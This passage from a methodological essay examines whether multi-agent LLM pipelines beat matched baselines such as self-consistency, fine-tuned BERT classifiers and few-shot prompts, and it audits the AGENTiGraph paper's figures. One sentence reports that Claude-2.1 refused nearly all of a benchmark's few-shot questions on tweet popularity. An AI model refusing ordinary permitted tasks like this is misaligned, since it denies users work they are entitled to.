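A single agent could also lose its advantage if it uses its context poorly. Let C̃ be the part of the context C that the model uses. The theorem shows that neither C̃ nor the messages M can contain more information about the answer than C, but it doesn't rank C̃ against M. Well-chosen messages could preserve more of that information than a single agent retains from a long or confusing context.

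To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent led the sequential pipeline by 24.3% to 21.7% on MuSiQue. At 70%, the pipeline led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Across 12 combinations of damage method and severity, the single agent led in eight, the pipeline led in three, and one was a tie. Adding irrelevant sentences never reversed the result.

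The reversal fits the theory but is weak evidence about long documents. The experiment damaged the model's own reasoning but not the question or the workers' written outputs, so the pipeline could still rely on those outputs.

There is some direct evidence that information gets lost between steps. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly with Gemini-2.5-Flash (19%), the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost the right answer in the same way on nine of the 72 questions that only the pipeline answered correctly (13%). These counts are too small to show whether the pipeline loses right answers more often.

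### Evidence that multi-agent systems use compute better

Wunderlich and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues tried only one setting of debate, on one set of maths problems. Their own study, from a student workshop at the 2026 ACL conference, tested 34 settings of four methods. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and measured compute by estimated processor time.

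One of the methods was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer a question, each copy in the next layer reads all the answers and writes a new one, and a final call combines the last set. The table gives each method's best result when every method is limited to about 20 times the compute of one chain-of-thought answer.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
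| Chain of thought | One answer | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | Ten samples | 68.7 |
| Debate | Four agents, two rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five copies, four layers | 71.4 |

Debate scored 1.3 points above self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points above it. The best mixture made 16 calls, many of them with long prompts, so it almost certainly used more compute than ten samples. But self-consistency had stopped improving at around ten samples, so it probably would not have caught up with more. The study's best evidence that combining answers can beat majority voting is a much smaller mixture, which scored 70.1% with only four calls, three for first answers and one to combine them.

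One possible reason is that a vote can only return the most common answer, while a model that reads all the answers can choose a rare but correct one. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests on hard science and logic questions, at least one of ten debating Qwen agents had the right answer 74.3% of the time, but the team's final answer was right only 60.7% of the time. A better way of combining answers could therefore improve accuracy, although the agents tended to adopt the majority view.

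The gains over self-consistency are uncertain. Treating the scores as independent samples gives gains of 1.3 ± 4.0 points for debate and 2.7 ± 4.0 for mixture-of-agents. A paired comparison would narrow these intervals, but Wunderlich and colleagues don't report how often the methods disagreed. Debate and mixture-of-agents also had many more settings to choose from, which gave them more chances of a lucky best score. However, the researchers point out that similar patterns appeared on a second benchmark and with an 8B model. They recommend self-consistency for budgets of up to three times that of a single answer.

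Matching processor time probably helped the multi-agent methods as well, because reading takes little of it. If the comparison had matched total tokens, the calls that read other answers would have used a far larger share of the budget.

*Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger lead with a smaller compute budget. Its pipeline, ClinicalAgents, works through medical cases in five stages, from referral to treatment. An orchestrator chooses which specialist agent to call next and can return to an earlier stage if evidence is missing. The team compared the pipeline with self-consistency on 2,023 cases from the MedChain benchmark, using GPT-5.2 for both. Self-consistency ran a fixed five-stage sequence of prompts three, five or seven times and took a majority vote.

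| System | Average score (0 to 1) | Tokens per case | Cost per case | Seconds, one call at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-consistency, three runs | 0.4573 | 45,265 | $0.12 | 732 |
| Self-consistency, seven runs | 0.4583 | 104,733 | $0.30 | 1,681 |
| ClinicalAgents | 0.5107 | 23,438 | $0.07 | 369 |

ClinicalAgents scored 0.052 higher than seven runs of the baseline while using about 22% as many tokens, so extra computation cannot explain the gain. But that token count is surprisingly low for a pipeline that is supposed to simulate several continuations of each candidate action before choosing one, so it would be worth checking which calls the count includes. ClinicalAgents is faster only if the seven baseline runs happen one after another. In parallel, they would take about 240 seconds, less than ClinicalAgents needed.

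ClinicalAgents could also consult medical guidelines and a store of past cases, which were unavailable to the baseline. Without that store, the pipeline still scored 0.4962 and kept 0.038 of its 0.052-point lead. Some of this remaining lead may come from the orchestrator's ability to go back to the patient's record for missing evidence.

Self-consistency was also a weak baseline on this task. Majority voting is hard to apply to lists of tests and written diagnoses, and increasing the number of runs from three to seven raised the score by only 0.001. A single few-shot prompt with chain-of-thought reasoning scored 0.4608 and a ReAct agent scored 0.4696, both higher than seven-run self-consistency. A ReAct agent with the same guidelines and past cases would be a better control. On four sets of single-turn medical questions, where answers are easier to compare, ClinicalAgents' gains over the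 other methods were not statistically significant.

### Automatically designed systems

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six methods that automatically design or configure a multi-agent system with a baseline of self-consistency with five samples. They measured compute in money and reported spending for every system, but did not equalize it. The table shows the most accurate automatic system for each task with GPT-5, followed by a pipeline that the researchers designed by hand.

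| Task | Self-consistency | Multi-agent system | Cost relative to self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.4 | 87.0 | 0.8 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced maths) | 33.9 | 38.2 | 11.1 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software fixes) | 57.1 | 56.0 | 0.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 83.9 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| SMFR (share trading records) | 57.0 | 63.0 | 1.9 |
| SMFR, pipeline designed by hand | 57.0 | 96.5 | 1.2 |

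The best of six automatic systems fails to beat a vote over five samples on three of the five tasks, even though picking the best of six favours the automatic systems. The baseline also had an advantage, because its figure is the best the researchers observed across their experiments.

Jwalapuram and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that automatic systems "consistently underperform" self-consistency. On HLE-Maths with GPT-5, one system scored 37.6% and cost only 27% more than the baseline. On GPQA-Diamond, the DyLAN system beat self-consistency by about four points at lower cost with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. These tests had fewer than 170 questions, so the exceptions may be due to chance, but the general claim needs to allow for them.

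The cost figures also include the search for a design, which happens only once. A design method called ADAS cost $832 on the 166 GPQA questions, but if a company reused the resulting system for a million questions, the search would add almost nothing to the cost of each one. Reuse could therefore shrink the reported cost gap of up to ten times, but it wouldn't change the finding that automatic systems failed to score higher.

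Many of the automatic systems were versions of the baseline. Of 14 final designs from AFlow, seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. A pipeline like this can easily beat a one-call prompt, but the gain comes from repeated sampling.

The hand-designed pipeline is the clearest case of structure helping. In SMFR, a model receives price tables and the trades of up to six investors, and must identify which investor could have reached a profit target first (or last). In the pipeline, one agent extracts the relevant data, another calculates each investor's position, and ordinary code compares the results. The pipeline raised GPT-5's score by nearly 40 points and cost 16% more. GPT-4o gained nothing, apparently because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors.

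Extra compute can't account for a gain of that size. The ability to run code might account for some of it, though, because the baseline lacked that ability. The researchers also designed the task to suit this way of dividing the work. Testing a single agent that can run code would show how much of the gain depends on dividing the work.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of task explains most of the disagreement. GSM8K, MuSiQue and GPQA questions are short and self-contained, and their answers are easy to compare. One long chain of reasoning or a vote is usually enough, and splitting the question mostly adds chances to lose information. The medical cases and trading records have parts that a designer can separate in advance, and each part needs only some of the material. In both studies, a hand-designed pipeline performed better with little or no extra compute.

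Task difficulty is a worse guide to whether multiple agents will help. Kim and colleagues' 45% rule predicts a multi-agent gain when the single agent scores below 45%. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored below 45% in six of Tran and Kiela's eight pairings of model and question set, but the best multi-agent design beat it in only one of those six.

The strength of the baseline matters almost as much. Self-consistency is hard to beat when answers are numbers or letters, but it barely improved on a single run in the medical study. Beating it there shows that the pipeline's gain didn't come from repeated sampling, but the pipeline might still do no better than a good single agent with the same records and tools.

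Different compute budgets explain part of the conflict over debate. Huang and colleagues stopped at nine responses, while self-consistency was still improving. Wunderlich and colleagues allowed enough compute for self-consistency to level off, used a compute measure that gives little weight to reading, and chose the best of many debate settings. Even so, only the first result is clearly distinguishable from chance. The safest reading is that debate has no proven advantage over voting on short questions at equal compute. Mixture-of-agents may have a small advantage for models that don't reason at length before answering, the only kind that Wunderlich and colleagues tested.

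A researcher can measure a new pipeline's cost per case and give the same budget to two controls. One is a single agent that reasons for longer, and the other is self-consistency with the tuned few-shot prompt. Both need access to the pipeline's documents and tools. If the pipeline costs less than two runs of the single agent, as ClinicalAgents did, the budget covers only one run, which is too few for a vote, so the pipeline should be compared with one good run.

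## Supervised classifiers and fine-tuned models as baselines

The controls so far all use a prompted large language model. When a task has a fixed set of labels, such as grades or types of customer query, a researcher can also train a much smaller model on labelled cases as a supervised classifier. Some pipeline studies, including *AGENTiGraph*, compare their system with a classifier based on the language model BERT. This baseline tests whether a small model can learn the task from labelled cases alone, without a pipeline, but it doesn't test whether the pipeline's structure helps.

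### How a fine-tuned BERT classifier works

Google released BERT in 2018. Its large version has 340 million weights and learned from 3.3 billion words, according to the survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025). BERT is an encoder, which means that it reads a whole text at once and turns it into lists of numbers instead of writing a reply. To make it a classifier, a researcher adds an output layer and trains the whole model on labelled cases:

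1. The encoder reads a text that begins with a special marker. It produces a list h of 1,024 numbers for that marker, which serves as a summary of the text.
2. The output layer turns h into one score per label, z = Wh + b. With 77 labels, W has 77 × 1,024 weights, which start out random.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.
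4. The loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct label. In this example it is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is.
5. Training adjusts W, b and the encoder's own weights to reduce the loss, and passes over the labelled cases several times.

The finished classifier gives the most probable label after reading the text once, without a prompt or examples.

### What a win and a loss show

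A pipeline and a BERT baseline differ in the model, the way it learns and usually the data. The pipeline may use a model a thousand times larger with only a dozen examples in its prompts, while BERT may have learned from thousands of labelled cases. A difference between their scores therefore can't isolate the effect of in-context learning or any other single cause.

If the pipeline beats a small supervised model, we learn little about whether its structure helped, since one plain prompt to the same large model might win by just as much. A loss is more informative because it shows that a small model can do better in a single pass, so anyone who has the labels may not need the pipeline. The pipeline could still be worth having if labels are scarce or the categories change every month.

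### MedAgentBoard

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He et al., 2025) contains examples of both outcomes. It compares multi-agent systems, single prompted models and conventional models trained for the specific task. The tasks were answering medical questions about texts or images, writing summaries for lay readers, predicting outcomes from patient records, and automating data analysis. The conventional models learned from each dataset's training cases, while the single-model prompts contained at most two examples.

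| Task and measure | Training cases | Best conventional | Best single model | Best multi-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, medical exam questions (accuracy) | 10,178 | 36.60 | 89.90 | 85.25 |
| PubMedQA, questions on research abstracts (accuracy) | 500 | 70.40 | 83.35 | 83.85 |
| PathVQA, pathology images (accuracy) | 19,755 | 91.40 | 74.50 | 75.90 |
| VQA-RAD, radiology images (accuracy) | 1,793 | 89.05 | 69.55 | 77.10 |
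| Cochrane, lay summaries (ROUGE-L) | 3,568 | 42.24 | 35.58 | 34.25 |
| MIMIC-IV, death in hospital (AUROC) | 8,750 | 94.28 | 85.99 | 82.91 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission within 30 days (AUROC) | 8,750 | 82.52 | 73.92 | 68.86 |
| TJH, death from COVID-19 (AUROC) | 140 | 99.02 | 95.72 | 93.58 |

(ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a system assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so guessing scores 50.)

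On MedQA, the best multi-agent system beat the best fine-tuned encoder by almost 49 points, but none of that lead is evidence that the multi-agent structure helped. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the agents, scored 77.50% with a plain prompt. With chain-of-thought reasoning and self-consistency, it scored 89.90%, higher than any of the multi-agent systems.

On the image questions, by contrast, models trained on such questions beat the best multi-agent systems by 12 to 16 points, too much to attribute to chance even with 200 test questions per dataset. On VQA-RAD, the multi-agent system beat the best single-model prompt by 7.6 points. That lead may be due to chance, but it illustrates that a pipeline can improve on a prompt and still be a worse choice than training a model when 1,793 labelled cases are available.

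The results for predictions from patient records need more careful interpretation because only 17 of the 200 MIMIC-IV test patients died. With so few deaths, the best conventional model's 11-point lead in AUROC over the best multi-agent system is only about twice its standard error. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding the few patients who die, separates the systems more clearly. On this measure, the best conventional model scored 81.93, the best single model 42.20 and the best multi-agent system 35.26.

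In Zhu and colleagues' TJH results, 140 labelled patients were enough for the best conventional model to beat every prompted system. This is evidence against their suggestion that prompted models might be useful for such predictions when data are extremely limited. A simple decision tree scored 92.20 on TJH, so a few laboratory values probably provide most of the predictive information, and a harder task might need far more labels.

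Conventional models lead on the summaries partly because ROUGE-L gives higher scores to the wording and style they learned from the training summaries. On SARI, which measures how well a text simplifies its source, a prompted model scored 37.84 on articles from the PLOS journals, compared with 37.43 for the best conventional model.

The multi-agent systems did best at automating data analysis, which had no conventional baseline. In one group of 12 modelling tasks, the OpenManus framework solved five correctly and the single model solved one. However, the frameworks could run Python code, while the single model could only write it, so tools may explain the difference.

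### A ladder of baselines

The choice of conventional baseline can determine whether an agent system appears better or worse than conventional methods. In predicting deaths on MIMIC-IV, the multi-agent system ColaCare scored 18 points above XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data that scored 64.62, but 11 points below AdaCare, a neural network designed for patient records. XGBoost received data from only each patient's last visit, whereas AdaCare received data from every visit. Testing several baselines of increasing strength makes it easier to spot when a result depends on the choice of baseline.

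| Baseline | How it works | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority class | Always gives the most common label | The score available without reading the case |
| Word counts with logistic regression | Learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in the text | How far vocabulary alone goes |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Adapts a small language model to the labels | Whether labels and a general knowledge of language are enough |
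| The pipeline's own model, fine-tuned on the same labels | Learns the labels through its weights, then answers in one call | Whether the large model still needs the pipeline's steps once it has learned from the labels |

A majority-class baseline is easy to forget because it requires no work. In the MIMIC-IV test set, 183 of 200 patients survived, so a system that always predicts survival has an accuracy of 91.5%. Its AUROC is 50, which is chance level, and this is one reason to prefer AUROC when one label is rare.

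If a classifier based on word counts does nearly as well as a pipeline, the task may require much less reasoning than its description suggests. The labels may also correlate with accidental features of the dataset. A well-known example is a collection of hotel reviews, half of them fake, in which the word "Chicago" helps predict the label (*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, 2025). A city's name isn't a general sign of honesty or deception, so a classifier that relies on it may fail on reviews of hotels elsewhere.

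Fine-tuning the pipeline's own model comes closest to a proper control, since it holds both the model and the labels constant. It can be expensive, and some providers don't allow it. If the model's internals are accessible, a cheaper option is to freeze it and train a small classifier on its internal states. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on true and false statements in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*. The best fine-tuned encoder was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a plain prompt to a model with about 8 billion weights and 89.3% for a classifier trained on such a model's internal states. So a pipeline could beat the encoder by ten points on this task just by using a model that knows more facts.

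### What a competent classifier reaches

Published results help a researcher judge whether a classifier is working properly. BANKING77 is a useful reference because it has many similar labels and results for several training sizes. It contains 13,083 customer queries to a bank, sorted into 77 intents such as "card lost" and "failed top-up". Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, introduced it and reported these accuracies:

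| Classifier | 10 labels per intent | 30 labels per intent | All training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, frozen | 67.55 | 80.07 | 87.19 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 83.42 | 90.03 | 93.66 |
| Two conversational encoders, frozen | 85.19 | 90.57 | 93.36 |

Fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 model, classifies most BANKING77 queries correctly after training on 770 labeled examples, ten for each of the 77 intents. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Tripling the number of examples removed 40% of the model's remaining errors. With ten examples per intent, it also reached 91.93% accuracy on CLINC150, which has 150 intents across ten subject areas, and 84.86% on HWU64, which has 64 intents. The number of intents is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Intents from a single area, like BANKING77's, are often easier to confuse.

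The choice of encoder and training method matters as much as the number of labels. Freezing BERT lowered its score by 16 points at the smallest training-set size. The encoders in the last row were pretrained on online conversations, and they beat fine-tuned BERT at that size even though only a small network on top of them was trained on the task. Fine-tuning can help with even fewer labels. *Exploring Zero and Few-shot Techniques for Intent Classification* (2023) found that fairly small instruction-tuned models, fine-tuned on one or three examples per intent, did better than larger models prompted without examples.

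Scores on the same dataset aren't always comparable. *RuleChef* (2026) reports that the large model Kimi-K2-Instruct, working from a prompt, correctly classified more than 98% of 200 BANKING77 queries. It also mentions that specialized classifiers reach 86% to 87% with ten labeled examples per intent. But the 200 queries cover only 25 of the intents, while the classifiers had to choose among all 77. A fair comparison would train a classifier on the same 25 intents and test it on the same queries.

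### Counting the labels

A comparison between a pipeline and a classifier needs a label budget, the number of labelled cases that each side may use. The procedure is:

1. Count every labelled case that the pipeline's designers used. This includes the examples in the prompts, the development set on which they compared versions, any stored cases in the pipeline's memory, and any cases they read before writing the instructions.
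2. Give the classifier the same cases, and count the ones it uses for tuning as part of its budget.
3. Train it on random subsets of increasing size, for example 50, 100, 200 and 400 cases, and continue past the pipeline's budget if more labels exist.
4. At each size, choose the learning rate and the number of training passes on development cases. If labels are too scarce for a separate set, use cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the development set.
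5. Repeat each run with several random seeds and several subsets, and report the average, the spread and any failed runs.
6. Plot accuracy against the number of labels. This is the learning curve. Draw the pipeline's score on the same plot.
7. Test every system again on shifted data, such as cases from another hospital, website or year.

The point where the learning curve crosses the pipeline's score is often more useful than a verdict on who won:

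n* = the smallest n for which S_classifier(n) ≥ S_pipeline.

Suppose a pipeline scores 88% on the full BANKING77 test. Fine-tuned BERT would need between 770 and 2,310 labels to match it. A bank could then compare the cost of labelling that many queries with the cost of running the pipeline. If the pipeline can also use more labels, its accuracy should be plotted against the number of labels too.

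A pipeline and a classifier can use the same number of labels but extract different amounts of information from them. Choosing the best of 20 prompts on a development set conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the labels, while training on 200 yes-or-no labels can convey up to 200 bits. Counting every label therefore favours the classifier, while counting only the examples in the prompts favours the pipeline. Running the classifier with each number of labels shows whether the choice matters. A designer who reads the errors and rewrites the instructions, as in most manual tuning, gets much more information from the development set than the 4.3 bits in this example.

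### A pipeline against both kinds of baseline

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, compared a pipeline with few-shot prompts and with fine-tuned models. Their pipeline, HypoGeniC, learns rules in plain English:

1. A model reads a few labelled cases and writes hypotheses, such as that hotel reviews mentioning a wedding are more likely to be truthful.
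2. For each further labelled case, the model makes one prediction with each of the highest-scoring hypotheses.
3. The system updates each hypothesis's score, which is its accuracy so far plus α√(log t / n). Here t is the number of training steps, n is the number of cases on which the system has tested the hypothesis, and α sets how strongly the system favours hypotheses with few tests.
4. Cases that enough hypotheses get wrong go into a pool. When the pool holds ten, the model writes new hypotheses from them, and the system keeps the best 3 or 20 overall.
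5. For a new case, the model applies one or more of the surviving hypotheses.

The three test tasks were detecting fake hotel reviews, picking the more popular of two headlines, and picking the more popular of two tweets. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on each.

| System | Labels | Hotel reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, few-shot | 3 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
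| GPT-3.5-turbo, HypoGeniC | up to 200 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| Claude-2.1, few-shot | 3 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude-2.1, HypoGeniC | up to 200 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa (an improved BERT) | 200 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 200 | 88.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 92.3 | 60.0 | 51.3 |

Few-shot prompting is a weak control for HypoGeniC. The prompt included three labelled examples, while the pipeline used up to 200, and few-shot prompting did little better than guessing on the hotel reviews. HypoGeniC's published average gain of 24.9 points over few-shot prompting on tweets is also inflated, as the researchers acknowledge, because Claude-2.1 refused nearly all the few-shot questions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, few-shot prompting scored one point higher than HypoGeniC.

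The fine-tuned models lead to opposite conclusions on different tasks. On hotel reviews, RoBERTa with 200 labels beat the best HypoGeniC result by 8.7 points (±6.4), so a builder with those labels would have no reason to use the pipeline for accuracy. On headlines and tweets, the fine-tuned models learned nothing from 200 labels, and HypoGeniC was about 12 points ahead. That lead comes mostly from what the large models could already do without examples. Claude-2.1 scored 59.0% on headlines with no examples, compared with 61.3% in the pipeline.

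With 1,000 labels, RoBERTa came within four points of HypoGeniC's best result on both popularity tasks. With 300 test cases, the interval around such a difference is about ±8 points. The reported HypoGeniC scores are also somewhat too high because they are the best over all settings, training sizes and ways of applying the hypotheses. The results suggest that n* is below 200 for the hotel reviews and probably around 1,000 or more for the other two tasks.

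On reviews from other cities and websites, RoBERTa fell from 84.0% to 73.0% and Llama-2-7B from 88.7% to 78.7%. HypoGeniC with Claude-2.1 scored 74.7%, close to its original result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues present its 1.7-point lead over RoBERTa as evidence of robustness, but a lead that small could easily be due to chance, and Llama-2-7B still scored four points higher than HypoGeniC. The results show more clearly that the shift removed most of the classifiers' advantage. This is consistent with the classifiers relying on cues like "Chicago", and testing only on the original reviews would not have revealed the drop.

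Later work on this kind of pipeline has mostly used prompted baselines. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested HypoGeniC with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on five shifted datasets. It beat three-example prompts by an average of 5.6 points across the ten comparisons, but more than half of the total gain came from one model on one task, detecting stories written by Llama. The average gain over the other nine comparisons was 2.8 points. On hotel reviews with Llama-3.1-70B, HypoGeniC scored 62.06%, below the few-shot prompt's 68.56%. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compares a newer pipeline with HypoGeniC, another hypothesis generator, and prompts with zero or three examples. Neither study lists a supervised classifier among its baselines, so readers cannot tell whether one trained on a few hundred labels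 would have done as well.

### Too many labels or too little tuning

Defenders of pipelines often object that a classifier has an unfair advantage because it gets more labeled examples. In some comparisons, the objection is justified. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which is a current model. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally.

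| Dataset | Training labels | Best encoder | Best prompted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 94.84 | 96.48 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of short phrases) | 47,144 | 94.42 | 94.41 |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 94.63 | 91.35 |
| DBPedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 560,000 | 99.40 | 98.83 |

The encoders learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of labels, while the prompts had at most a few examples per class. The study doesn't report encoder scores for smaller training sets, so it can't show how many of those labels were necessary. A company that already has the labels would save money by using an encoder. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that classifying a million AG News texts costs $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted model, excluding labelling and training costs.

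This advantage needs no correction when a builder already has the labels, but a causal claim requires matched budgets. The large model may also have an advantage, since its training text could include public datasets like these, along with their answers.

The opposite objection is that researchers often train the classifier badly, which makes the pipeline look better by comparison. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate, dropout rate and ten epochs for every encoder, without tuning. Their encoders still won on most of the six datasets. On Chinese hate speech, for example, the best encoder was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a prompted 7-billion-parameter model. Better tuning could only have widened that gap, though it might have narrowed the one on the true and false statements, where the encoders lost.

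Bad settings can lower a classifier's score by more than most pipelines raise it. With ten labels per intent on BANKING77, frozen BERT scored anywhere from 57.0% to 67.8%, depending on the settings of the network on top of it. The two conversational encoders stayed between 84.8% and 85.5%. This stability helps when labels are scarce, because fewer of them are needed for tuning and more can go to training. Fine-tuned BERT also failed to learn in 2% of runs, which Casanueva and colleagues left out of their averages. A researcher who trains only once could get such a run and conclude that classifiers can't do the task. If a classifier scores near the majority-class baseline, it is worth checking that it can at least fit its training cases and reproduce a published result.

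How the labels were defined also affects the outcome. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that models prompted without examples matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but most did worse than the encoder on genre and topic. The genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines, which a model can't apply unless they are in its prompt or its training data. A pipeline with detailed definitions in its prompts could therefore beat a plain prompt on such a task because it has information about the guidelines, as a fine-tuned classifier does.

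### The same model, fine-tuned and prompted

Fine-tuning the pipeline's own model removes the difference in model size, but not the difference in how the model learns. Let L be a set of labelled cases that both sides use. Then

S(pipeline, L) − S(fine-tuned, L) = [S(pipeline, L) − S(few-shot, L)] + [S(few-shot, L) − S(fine-tuned, L)].

If instructions, information and compute also match, the first bracket is the scaffolding gain. The second is the effect of learning from the prompt instead of by updating the weights. This effect can be large even without a pipeline.

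Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model invented facts, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could draw conclusions from them. One dataset described fictional celebrities, with the name before the description. When the test gave the description and asked for the name, the prompted model was almost always right and the fine-tuned model almost always wrong. The prompted model also did better on syllogisms with nonsense words.

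The gap between fine-tuning and prompting depends on how the researcher fine-tunes. When the model also trained on rephrasings and inferences it had generated from the training facts, fine-tuning matched prompting and in many cases outperformed it. This takes more computation during training but no additional facts. Ordinary classification is also easier for a fine-tuned model than these tests were, because new cases usually resemble the training cases, whereas a reversed fact has a form the model never saw in training.

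Earlier comparisons often did not isolate the effect of the learning method. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which the fine-tuned model was larger than the prompted one, and notes that models may have seen the test data during their original training. Its experiments avoid this contamination by using formal languages, which are artificial sets of strings defined by rules.

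Running both the few-shot prompt and the fine-tuned model also helps diagnose a weak prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) considers labelled cases that come from the same task as the new case and fit in the model's context. It proves that if the model retains what it read, any advantage of fine-tuning is a lower bound on the information that the prompted model had available but failed to use. The bound concerns information and translates only loosely into accuracy, but a fine-tuned model that clearly beats the few-shot prompt on the same cases suggests that the prompt could be improved. A pipeline's lead over that prompt may then come from helping the model use its examples, which selecting or ordering them better might do in a single call.

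## Auditing a published claim: the AGENTiGraph controls

The AGENTiGraph paper is a good case for trying out these controls because Zhao and colleagues added two of them, a few-shot prompt and a fine-tuned BERT classifier, to show that their pipeline's gains come "not just from in-context learning". An October 2024 version of the paper had only zero-shot baselines. The 2025 version repeats the earlier scores unchanged and adds the other two baselines.

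### The pipeline and the test

AGENTiGraph lets people question and edit a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them, in ordinary language. The pipeline has seven steps, each with its own prompt:

1. Classify the user's query as one of seven types.
2. Extract the concepts and relations in the query and match them to the graph.
3. Break the request into an ordered list of tasks.
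4. Write a database query for each task, and revise it if the results call for that.
5. Draw inferences from the results.
6. Write the answer.
7. Add new concepts and relations to the graph.

The test set contains 3,500 queries from imagined students of natural language processing, 500 for each of seven types. Six types come from TutorQA, a benchmark of 1,200 expert-validated questions and answers introduced in *Graphusion* (2024). These queries ask whether two concepts are related, what to learn before a topic, how to get from one topic to another, which concepts belong together, what is missing from part of the graph, or how to use an idea in a project. The seventh type is free-form questions. Language models wrote the queries, and experts reviewed a sample.

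Zhao and colleagues report two main measures. Classification accuracy is the share of queries that a system assigns to the right type. Execution success is the share for which it generates a valid output, but they don't define "valid" or say who judged the outputs.

### About half of the gain remains

GPT-4 is the only model that Zhao and colleagues tested in all three conditions.

| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Pipeline | Few-shot minus zero-shot | Pipeline minus few-shot |
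| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification accuracy | 78.45 | 85.32 | 92.34 | 6.87 | 7.02 |
| Execution success | 71.23 | 78.05 | 87.78 | 6.82 | 9.73 |

The few-shot prompt recovers 6.87 of the pipeline's 13.89-point gain in accuracy, or 49%. It also recovers 6.82 of the 16.55-point gain in execution success, or 41%. The pipeline's advantage therefore looks about twice as large in the 2024 version's zero-shot comparison as it does against the few-shot prompt.

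Chance is very unlikely to explain the remainder. If we treat the two runs as independent samples of 3,500 queries, it is 7.0 ± 1.5 points for accuracy and 9.7 ± 1.7 for execution success. A paired test would be significant however the errors overlap. In the least favorable case, where the two systems never fail on the same query, they would disagree on about 782 queries and McNemar's statistic would be about 77, far above the threshold of 3.84.

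The queries may not be independent, however. They were generated in batches of ten, and queries from the same batch may resemble each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows that related questions can make the true standard error three times the naive one. In the worst case here, each batch would carry only as much information as a single query. That would widen the interval to ±4.6 points, which still excludes zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for a 60% underestimate would give ±3.7 points.

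Some of the published numbers don't fit the test set the paper describes. With 3,500 queries, 3,329 correct answers would give 95.11% and 3,330 would give 95.14%, so the headline accuracy of 95.12% can't come from one pass over all of them. Neither can the few-shot score of 85.32%. The pipeline's F1 score with GPT-4, 89.12, is also too low for its accuracy of 92.34%. With seven query types of equal size, that accuracy implies an average F1 of at least 91.1, even if all the errors fall on one type. Averaging over several runs or leaving out failed queries could explain the accuracies, and unequal types or another definition of F1 could explain the F1 score. Resolving these discrepancies probably wouldn't remove a seven-point gap, but the paper should report the number of queries and runs behind each score.

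### One call produces the label

The step that assigns the label gives reason to doubt that the seven-point remainder in accuracy is an effect of the pipeline's structure. Zhao and colleagues printed the pipeline's prompts in the 2024 version. Since the pipeline's scores are the same in both versions, these prompts presumably produced them.

The first prompt lists the seven types, gives three solved examples and instructs the model to classify the input. The later steps take that label as an input, and their prompts contain no instruction to reconsider it. The classification score therefore appears to measure a single few-shot call. If so, the accuracy comparison is between two few-shot prompts, and the later steps, including planning and graph queries, can't have contributed to the 7.02 points.

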